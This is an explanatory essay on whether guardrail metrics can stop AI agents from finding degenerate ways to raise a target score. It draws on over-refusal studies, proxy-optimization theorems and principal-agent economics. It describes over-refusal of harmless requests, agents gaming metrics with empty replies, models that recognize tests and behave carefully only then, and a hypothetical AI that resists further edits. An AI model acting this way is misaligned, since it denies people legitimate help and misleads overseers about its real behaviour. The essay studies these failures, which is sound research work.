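# Whether adding guardrail metrics can rule out every degenerate solution

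## What guardrail metrics and degenerate solutions are

A guardrail metric is a second measurement that must not get worse while someone raises a first one, the target metric. Software companies use guardrails when they test changes to a product, and AI developers use them when they train models to behave more safely. They need guardrails because it is often easy to raise a single number in a way that achieves nothing. When developers find such a trick, they usually add a guardrail against it. Researchers disagree about whether enough well-chosen guardrails could rule out every worthless way of raising the number.

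### A refusal score in numbers

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. She sends it 100 of them, and the starting model refuses 60. An AI agent told to raise that count can easily get it to 100 by training the model to refuse everything. So the developer adds 100 harmless requests and counts how many the model answers. The starting model answers 95 of these, while the model that refuses everything answers none, so the second count rules it out.

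A third model refuses 99 of the harmful requests and replies to 98 of the harmless ones, so it beats the starting model on both counts. But its replies are vague paragraphs that restate the question and suggest asking an expert. Only 10 of them would help the person who asked, compared with 90 of the starting model's. The second count doesn't reflect this drop because it includes every reply, helpful or not.

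Something close to the refuse-everything model exists. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B after latent adversarial training, a method that disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well regardless. The training made attacks much less likely to succeed, but it also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that look alarming from 53% to 99%. The set consists of prompts that popular models wrongly refuse, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. A different training method reached comparable safety with 66% refusals, so that level of safety did not require refusing 99% of the prompts. Merzouk and colleagues explain that standard capability tests do not reveal the problem because they consist of plain questions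 about knowledge and arithmetic, which a model that refuses anything sensitive will still answer. A developer with only those tests as guardrails could well have approved the model.

The third model is my-numbers-only in its extreme form, but milder versions are easy to find.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked three human raters to judge replies to 200 harmless prompts. Under the best of three training methods, the model refused 10% of the prompts, but only 76% of its replies avoided refusal and also scored at least four out of five for both helpfulness and correctness. The remaining 14% didn't refuse but scored below four on at least one of those measures. Nobody had trained the model to exploit that gap, so the result shows that an agent could behave like the third model, not that it will. *RefusalBench* (2026) found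 a similar gap with biology questions. It reports a refusal rate of 20% on benign research prompts, or 38% if partial and evasive answers also count as refusals.

A developer can add a third measurement. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a test that detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would pass as an answer. The test therefore also measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, to check that the replies are coherent. This catches gibberish, but a fluent, empty paragraph would still pass.

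### The terms

In the example, the share of harmful requests refused is the target metric and the share of harmless requests answered is a guardrail. This guardrail is also a *counterweight*, because the developer chose it knowing that the easiest known trick for raising the target metric makes it worse. The target metric and its guardrails together form the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in for what the developer wants.

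A *degenerate solution* scores well on the target metric without achieving what the metric stands for. The model that refuses everything and the model that gives empty replies are both examples. A *degenerate direction* is a kind of change that raises the target metric while damaging something that matters, such as refusing more requests. A model can go part of the way in that direction. One that refuses 99 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones is worse than it needs to be without being absurd. An *omitted attribute* is something people value that neither the target metric nor any guardrail measures. When only the two counts are measured, the usefulness of the replies is an omitted attribute.

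*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests. A common example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is refusing the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a stuck computer program. Early safety tests consisted mostly of unsafe prompts, and *XSTest* (2023) added safe ones to test for over-refusal as well.

Two comparisons of models disagree about how safety scores relate to over-refusal. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), they rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.836; the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign prompts. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which covers 21 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests are almost uncorrelated. One model there, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Different models and prompts may account for the disagreement.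 Either result is a reason to measure both, since a high safety score can mask over-refusal if the two rise together, and neither measure can substitute for the other if they don't.

Developers now routinely publish such pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without extra instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. On Anthropic's consumer site, with safety instructions added, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The rate of harmless responses rose much more than the rate of refusals of benign requests, whereas a model that refuses everything would score 100% on both.

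### The forms a guardrail takes

A guardrail can affect a decision in several ways. A *gate* disqualifies any solution that fails a check, whatever its score. A *weighted penalty* lowers the score for each point lost on the guardrail. A *combined score* merges the measurements into one number, for example by taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

The table shows all three applied to five invented models. To pass the gate, a model must answer at least 90% of harmless requests. The penalty is a weight *w* times the amount by which the model's answer rate on those requests falls below the starting model's 95%.

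| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Useful replies | Score with gate | Penalty, *w* = 0.2 | Penalty, *w* = 1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 95% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | out | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Overcautious | 99% | 70% | 66% | out | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Careful | 90% | 93% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
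| Empty replies | 99% | 98% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The gate rejects the overcautious model, just as it rejects the model that refuses everything. The geometric mean doesn't reject the overcautious model but ranks it below the careful model. Under the penalty, the overcautious model beats the careful model if the weight is below about 0.39 and loses if it is above that. The weight sets the trade-off between refusals and answers, so a developer who sets it too low accepts a bad trade-off in advance. The model with empty replies comes first in every scoring column, because no way of combining two metrics can account for something that neither of them measures.

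Published work uses all of these forms. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applies a gate to methods for making models refuse selectively. It treats any method that causes over-refusal on more than 10% of benign prompts as unfit for deployment, however many harmful prompts the method stops. *SafeSearch* (2025) builds the guardrail into training as a reward for helpfulness. The resulting search agent refused fewer than 15% of prompts on an over-refusal test, while a comparison agent refused more than twice as many, which suggests that the helpfulness reward kept refusals low.

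Combined scores differ in how much they penalize a collapse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful requests refused, and precision is the share of refusals that were justified. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that refuses half the harmful requests and no harmless ones also gets 0.67. The geometric mean in the table gives the first model 0 and the second 0.71.

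A geometric mean can also demand more than a guardrail does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, score a training method on several safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark they compute the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then take the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third gets an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero. A method therefore has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero, whereas a guardrail metric only has to hold steady. They use a gate for general capability, which they want to preserve rather than raise.

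When guardrails are used as gates, a long list of them will block most good changes unless the tests are adjusted for the number of guardrails. This problem is familiar from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes a rule under which the company ships a change only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail demonstrably stays within a set margin, and no check detects damage or a faulty experiment. Suppose each guardrail test gives a sound change an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the change has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of passing five tests and an 11% chance of passing ten. Spotify compensates by designing each test to have a higher chance of passing sound changes, which generally takes more data.

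### Why agents make the question harder

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. How severe this is depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard the search pushes on the metric, and AI agents push hard. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, automated researchers produced 1,601 training methods across ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the winner for each kind was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), on an earlier experiment, raises the possibility that agents could "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take good research taste. That many attempts will also turn up exploits.

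Suppose one method in a hundred is a degenerate solution that passes every guardrail and outscores every legitimate method. A person who tries five methods has about a 5% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 150 methods against the same guardrails has about a 78% chance, and because it keeps the highest-scoring method, it will submit a degenerate solution if it finds one.

Optimization pressure is also hard to reduce by limiting attempts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. They report that a cap suppressed exploits only when it was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same exploits reappeared.

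Unmeasured attributes remain a worry even when a search appears to have gone well. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study with 1,601 methods that the accepted methods "may have degraded other important capabilities that we didn't measure".

### "Every", "most" and "enough for this search"

People who argue about guardrails often have different claims in mind. The strongest is that guardrails rule out every degenerate solution, so any possible solution that scores well on the target metric and passes the guardrails is actually good. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and the model with empty replies is one for the pair of counts above. No number of successes can prove the claim, because it also covers solutions that nobody has tried.

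A weaker claim is that guardrails catch most of the degenerate solutions that occur in practice. Because this claim is about frequency, a single counterexample is only weak evidence against it. Testing it requires collecting failures that agents produce and counting how many the guardrails miss.

The third claim is that a particular search, with a given agent, budget and set of guardrails, will probably end in a good solution. This can be true even when the first claim is false, because a weak search may never find the gap that a stronger one would. It can also be false even when the second claim is true. If guardrails catch 95 out of 100 degenerate solutions and the other five have the highest scores of all, the search will return one of the five.

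The three main positions in the debate differ partly in which of these claims they address. One is that an agent can always exploit something the metrics don't measure, however many guardrails a developer adds. Another is that a few well-chosen guardrails catch most failures, because the failures that occur tend to be familiar and easy to produce. Both can be true, because guardrails can catch most failures without catching every one. The third is that developers should limit the agent's search for solutions, or keep some tests out of its reach, because whether a set of guardrails is enough depends on how hard the agent optimizes against it.

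## The case that some direction always stays open

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome can be very bad for them even though the score is excellent. People who take this view of guardrails will say that each new metric raises k by one, but k never reaches n.

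An unmeasured variable gets pushed toward an extreme when it trades off against variables that affect the score. If it has no connection to the score, nothing pushes it either way. In the refusal example, harmful requests are hard to tell from harmless ones, and a vague reply is safe in both cases because it gives nothing away if the request is harmful and still counts as a reply if the request is harmless. Vaguer replies therefore raise the score but are less useful. Russell's "often" allows for cases where no such connection exists, so much of the argument depends on how common these connections are.

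### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes what might happen when developers add guardrails one at a time. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and organizes files, because those are the best options it can find. When the programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points whenever it administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine.

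The programmers then penalize every prohibited drug, and the AI looks into inventing a new one. They penalize forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans a separate machine to do the job. They penalize machines, and it plans to pay humans. They penalize that too, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When they penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to harmless chores. Later it becomes capable enough to resist further edits, and it finds the option of altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

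In each round i, the AI's objective is Uᵢ, and its best available option is Xᵢ, which people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new objective Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI's behaviour becomes acceptable. Then the AI's range of options grows, and its new best option is very similar to Xᵢ, with just enough changed to escape Pᵢ. This happens because the penalty removes Xᵢ but leaves in place whatever made Xᵢ score well. For example, counting answers to harmless requests rules out refusing everything, but saying as little as possible is still safe, so the next best option is to give empty replies.

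Arbital lists three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies its objective, so that blocking one route leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for people to describe every option near the one they want to block. And the AI must lack an exact test of what people value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, since a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square is almost the centre. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need endless patches to define good play. Writing replies to arbitrary questions meets all three conditions.

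The argument is weaker for an agent whose options don't grow. Blocking Xᵢ leaves a next-best option, but that option may score less than honest work, in which case no more patches are needed. In the happiness story, the AI does go back to its chores, and the trouble returns only because the AI becomes more capable. The story is also invented, and its only real-life evidence is that people find the nearest loophole after a government outlaws a profitable practice. Records of repeated patching are more direct evidence of how often AI agents do the same.

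A commenter on the entry objected that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". The commenter saw the argument as a good reason to avoid explicit objectives altogether. The reply was that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space whatever their designers intend. Automated safety research has since made the disagreement less hypothetical, because an agent that must raise a safety score while passing a capability check is maximizing one thing subject to a penalty on another.

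### A model with shared resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this worry and prove when it comes true. A state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and its true value to people, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those J.

A constraint function C represents limited resources. It rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i also can't fall below a floor bᵢ. The agent starts from some initial state and can take any route through feasible states, as long as its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible score.

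Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The designers measure revenue and engagement because those are easier to measure than well-being. As the system optimizes these two, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens with every other pair the designers could have chosen.

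By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a final point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose one omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the earlier state was not the final one.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to gates, because it covers proxies that keep rising with every measured attribute, and a solution gains nothing by passing a gate by a wider margin. But the agent can still make the same swap, lowering an omitted attribute and raising the target metric without changing any attribute that a gate protects. If the target draws on the same resources as the protected attributes, the agent can also gain by reducing those attributes to the lowest level that passes.

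Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the floor need not be a disaster, so they ask when it must be. Theorem 2 assumes that, for every level of value u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. When this holds, there is a level B for any u, however low, and any attribute that a proxy omits. If that attribute's floor lies below B, optimizing the proxy drives true value down to u or lower.

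The proof starts from the set of states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the agent can again lower the omitted attribute a little from that state and raise a measured one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than anything in the set, so it is worth less than u. An agent that keeps approaching the highest feasible score will therefore leave the set.

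The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the world can keep changing in some direction forever without reaching an impossible state or falling below some level of value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use that direction to construct a proxy and a route for the agent that raises the proxy score as far as possible while repeatedly returning to states worth at least that level.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. They assume that value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and that a unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Under these assumptions, they show that the set is compact if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. As an agent keeps moving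 resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one, each further unit of resources then takes more value from the omitted attribute and adds less through the measured one.

They study two remedies, which are to hold the omitted attributes constant and to let people revise the proxy as the agent goes along.

### Five attributes and ten units

A small example shows how much depends on the floor. Suppose five attributes share 10 units of a resource, each attribute has a floor of 0.01, and true value is the sum of the attributes' natural logarithms. An even split gives each attribute 2 units, for a value of 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.47.

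If the developer measures only four of the attributes, the agent maximizes the sum of those four logarithms. The omitted attribute falls to 0.01, and each measured one gets 9.99 / 4, or just under 2.5 units. The true value is 4 × ln 2.4975 + ln 0.01, which is 3.66 − 4.61, or about −0.9. Compared with the even split, the four measured logarithms rise by a total of 0.89, while the omitted one falls by 5.30.

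The last column of the table repeats the exercise with square roots in place of logarithms and a floor of zero.

| Attributes measured | Units for each measured attribute (log case) | Value with logarithms, floor 0.01 | Value with square roots, floor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.96 | −16.1 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.99 | −10.6 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −5.6 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 2.50 | −0.9 | 6.32 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.47 | 7.07 |

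Both curves have diminishing returns, and in both cases the omitted attributes go to their floors, as Theorem 1 requires. With logarithms, the result is still more than 4 points worse than the even split when only one attribute is missing. With square roots, measuring four of the five attributes achieves 89% of the best possible value, which a developer might reasonably accept.

The two cases differ in how far an omitted attribute can lower the value. The logarithm falls without limit as an attribute approaches zero, so a lower floor always makes the outcome worse. With four attributes measured, a floor of 0.1 gives a value of 1.3 and a floor of 0.001 gives −3.2. A value of −10 would require a floor of about one millionth. As in Theorem 2, for any level of value, some floor is low enough to take the outcome below it. With square roots, an omitted attribute's contribution can't fall below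 zero.

In practice, the harm from an omitted attribute can be limited or very large. If a chatbot's replies become completely useless, the developer can go back to the old version. But if the chatbot becomes willing to help with a biological attack, the harm could far exceed any value the chatbot ever had.

Guardrails that only have to hold steady do slightly worse than the table suggests. If the agent starts from the even split and must raise one attribute while keeping three others at 2 units or more, the target rises to 3.99 and the unguarded attribute drops to 0.01, for a value of −1.1 with logarithms. A fourth guardrail would prevent the loss, but it would also prevent any gain, since every unit is already in use. An agent that invents a better training method gets more out of the same resources, but the model leaves this out by keeping C fixed. It describes an agent that redistributes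 what is already possible, so it fits some searches reasonably well and others poorly.

### When the floor comes to the rescue

The philosopher Sven Neth's critique in *Against Proxy Optimization* also centers on the floor. He thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right to worry about proxies but that their Theorem 2 explains the problem badly. The theorem shows only that optimization would be ruinous if some floor were low enough, and the actual floor may be much higher.

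His example has two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That is much worse for someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but slightly better for someone who started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, even though the proxy ignored beauty and the compactness condition holds.

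Neth also finds the compactness condition too strict. It excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, because moving ever further in a bad direction can't push the value below that limit. Yet a proxy can still do damage when value has a lower limit. He shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. This leaves the best state and the agent's final state unchanged, but the condition no longer holds.

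He proposes a replacement, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Unlike the compactness condition, Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, not a particular scale of value.

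In the five-attribute example, starting from the even split satisfies Actual Balance with either logarithms or square roots. But suppose each attribute starts with 1 unit and the other 5 units lie idle, so the initial value is 0 with logarithms and 5 with square roots. Logarithms still satisfy the condition, because the best state with one attribute at its floor is worth −0.9. Square roots don't, because an agent that optimizes three or four of the attributes raises the value to 5.48 or 6.32. The case against guardrails is therefore stronger when the starting point is already good than when it leaves a lot unused. A chatbot that already gives useful replies has a good starting point on usefulness, since few people would trade it for one that never helps anybody.

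All of these results concern the long run. Neither Theorem 1 nor Actual Balance shows how soon the decline begins, and Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy can help for a while. A search that stops after 150 attempts might end before the decline begins or after it.

### Teachers, contractors and reward models

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about people three decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested.

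In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and an employer observes imperfect signals of that effort and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on the signals. The employer must choose the bonus rate for each signal. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, basic skills. The best bonus rate for it is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

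B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe the curvature of the agent's cost of effort, and C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The denominator adjusts for the agent's risk aversion, r, and the measurement noise, σ₁².

With a perfect measurement, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. If they don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus rate is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate drops to 0.5. If the two are equal, it drops to zero, so the employer should pay nothing for test scores even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises above 1, because rewarding basic skills also encourages the teaching that nobody can measure.

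A second result concerns home remodelling. The owner can measure some parts of a contractor's work, such as finishing on time, but not others, such as attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes for the contractor, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is happy to divide that work as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all the effort into finishing on time, which would make the job worthless, so the best contract has no bonus.

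The same analysis also partly supports guardrails. Bonuses for punctuality are common in commercial construction, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. They also note that factories that pay by the piece tend to monitor quality carefully. In both cases, measuring quality makes it safe to reward punctuality or output. The employer only needs to measure the parts of the job that would otherwise suffer.

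*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this economics to AI. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K < N. The agent has a limited budget of effort, with diminishing returns on each dimension. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. The agent acts as if an evaluated dimension had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is its true importance and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation. An unevaluated dimension gets only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

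The theorem shows that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that nobody evaluates, and that overall quality falls short of the best possible. The shortfall can be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is evaluated, with r = w = 1, λ = 0.5 and quality equal to the square root of effort. The agent gives the evaluated dimension 80% of its effort instead of 50%, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, the agent gives it 99% and the shortfall is 23%. The theorem establishes that some loss is inevitable in the model, which is a much weaker claim than Theorem 2's claim of ruin.

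Its claim to cover every kind of evaluation is also too strong. Wang and Huang count an evaluator that gives one overall score as covering a single dimension, however much the evaluator takes into account. But a single score can depend on all N dimensions. If it equaled their true weighted sum, an agent that maximized it would do exactly the right thing. No developer has such a score, because evaluators make mistakes and weigh things wrongly, not because the score is a single number.

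### Does coverage fall to zero as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Every tool adds at least one dimension of quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent can misuse one tool's output in another. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, T tools give at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, which grows as T². Evaluating each dimension takes some minimum amount of resources. If the resources available for evaluation grow more slowly than T², the evaluated share K/N must approach zero as T grows.

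The mathematics is correct, but the number of interacting tools determines how soon coverage falls. The table assumes that each tool comes with enough money to evaluate five dimensions.

| Tools | Every pair interacts | One pair in ten interacts | Each tool interacts with four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 84% | 100% |
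| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

In the last column, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of tools, so the budget keeps up. Wang and Huang defend a constant α by arguing that if no tools interacted, there would be no point in combining them. That argument rules out an α of zero, but not a system in which each tool works with a handful of others. Software engineers design such systems on purpose. The percentages also weight every dimension equally, while a developer would evaluate the important ones first.

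Even where coverage falls to zero, the damage need not keep growing. Wang and Huang conclude that it does because they assume distortion rises steadily as coverage falls, but their first theorem proves only that some distortion exists. In their own model, with many equally important dimensions, square-root returns and λ = 0.5 as before, the shortfall in quality is 1% when the evaluation covers 90% of the dimensions and peaks at about 6% when it covers a third. The shortfall then shrinks to 3.5% at 10% coverage and 0.5% at 1%. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it has almost no influence on where the effort goes, so the agent falls back on its original priorities, which in this model are the right ones.

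The result therefore depends on how much effort the agent puts into dimensions that nobody evaluates. If λ is 1, it puts in none, and quality is proportional to the square root of coverage. At 10% coverage the agent achieves 32% of the best possible quality, and at 1% coverage it achieves 10%. For such an agent, the conclusion about tools holds wherever coverage actually falls. To help settle the matter, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring how its work changes on dimensions outside the evaluation.

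### Measuring everything and still failing

In the theorems so far, the problem comes from attributes that the proxy omits. Neth points out that a proxy can also be flawed in other ways. It can include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, for example by using x + y when the true value is 3x + y. It can also measure something that people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value, as a step count accompanies health.

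Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade those attributes off differently than people do. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimizing it hard enough brings the expected true value down to η or below, whatever the starting point or optimization method. They prove that if the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some *efficient* state, one in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, is worth η or less to people.

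Some direction always stays open because each efficient state maximizes some proxy that rises with every attribute. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. In one efficient state, the agent serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero, and this state maximizes some proxy that rewards both meals and satisfaction.

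In the five-attribute example, a developer could measure all five attributes and award 1.1 points for each unit of the first and 1 point for each unit of the others. The agent would still get the most points by putting everything it can into the first attribute, so the true value, computed with logarithms, would be −16.1, the same as if the developer had measured only one attribute.

That proxy causes trouble because it gives the same reward for the tenth unit of an attribute as for the first, although the tenth is worth much less to people. Suppose the developer instead uses a weighted sum of logarithms and mistakenly gives the first attribute twice the weight of each of the others. The agent then allocates 3.33 units to the first and 1.67 to each of the rest, and true value falls only from 3.47 to 3.25. Even if that weight is ten times too large, true value is still 0.6. A geometric mean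 gives the same protection, because maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms. So once a developer has measured everything that matters, a score that penalizes neglect of any one attribute can tolerate large errors in the weights.

Cross and colleagues also consider developers who compare the agent's values with people's values directly, by testing how often the two disagree. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible arrangements. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1. It disagrees with people about only one arrangement in four, yet it will choose the crash every time.

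In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, Cross and colleagues prove that a test rules out every catastrophic set of values only if it allows no disagreement with people's values. A world of 20 on-off switches has more than a million states, so a test that tolerated one error in a million would let a catastrophic agent through. The requirement is looser if people consider many states perfect, because the agent must then be wrong about all of them and at least one other before a catastrophe is certain. If 30 states out of 100 are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 31. In a continuous world, no such test is enough, however strict. A set of values can match people's almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike at the worst possible state, which a powerful enough optimizer will reach.

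This is the strongest support for the claim that guardrails can't rule out every degenerate solution, and it applies even to developers who have thought of everything people value. But the proof shows only that a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophic proxy requires knowing which values training tends to produce. It seems plausible that training favors simple values, but the probability of any particular set of values then depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has yet worked out which language corresponds to a real training process.

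## The case that a few well-chosen counterweights are enough

Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy can pass a very strict test and still reward a catastrophic choice, but that choice can't do any harm until an agent finds it. People who favour counterweights argue that agents usually find something easier first. If so, a developer only needs to block the exploits that are easier than doing the work properly.

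### Blocking only the cheap exploits

Suppose an agent must raise a refusal score. The honest way is to train the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes 10 hours. Refusing everything takes 1 hour, refusing any prompt that contains an alarming word takes 2, and giving vague, empty replies takes 3. Working out which prompts are in the test and training on only those takes 20 hours, and training the model to recognize a test and be careful only then takes 50. These figures are invented for illustration.

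If the agent takes the quickest route to a good score, three guardrails are enough. The developer counts how many ordinary harmless requests the model answers, counts how many harmless but alarming-looking requests it answers, and rates how useful the replies are. The 20-hour and 50-hour exploits stay open, but the agent has no reason to use them when honest work is faster. A thousand more exploits that take more than 10 hours wouldn't change this, so it doesn't matter that the guardrails never cover everything people value.

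The developer might need even fewer guardrails. All three quick exploits produce useless replies to harmless requests that look alarming, so a usefulness rating on those requests alone would catch them. It is also enough for a guardrail to turn a 3-hour exploit into an 11-hour one, even if the exploit remains possible.

A more capable agent can change the result, as the table shows.

| Route | Original agent | Everything takes half the time | Exploits speed up more than honest work |
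|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Refuse alarming words | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Give empty replies | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Work out the test prompts | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Recognize tests | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Honest work | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Guardrails needed | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Three guardrails still suffice if the agent becomes twice as fast at everything. They no longer suffice in the last column, where exploits take a fifth of the time but honest work only drops from 10 hours to 8, so working out the test prompts becomes the quickest route left. The guardrails can also make an exploit the quickest route by slowing honest work. If satisfying all three makes honest work take 21 hours, even the original agent will prefer the 20-hour exploit.

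Real searches don't always take the quickest route either. Suppose the agent finds routes at random, each after an average wait equal to the hours the original agent needed for it, and submits the first solution that passes. It would submit honest work 5% of the time without guardrails, 59% with the three guardrails, and 83% if the developer also protected the test prompts. An agent that keeps searching and submits its highest-scoring solution is harder to stop. After 200 hours, it would have a 98% chance of having found the 50-hour exploit, and it would submit that exploit if it outscored honest work. For such an agent, an exploit takes too long to find only if it takes more time than the whole budget allows.

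The main reply to this argument is that guardrails rely on patterns that hold in familiar cases. For example, models that answer more harmless requests are usually more useful, but a model that answers them with empty replies is not. An agent that pushes a model far from ordinary behaviour is more likely to produce such exceptions.

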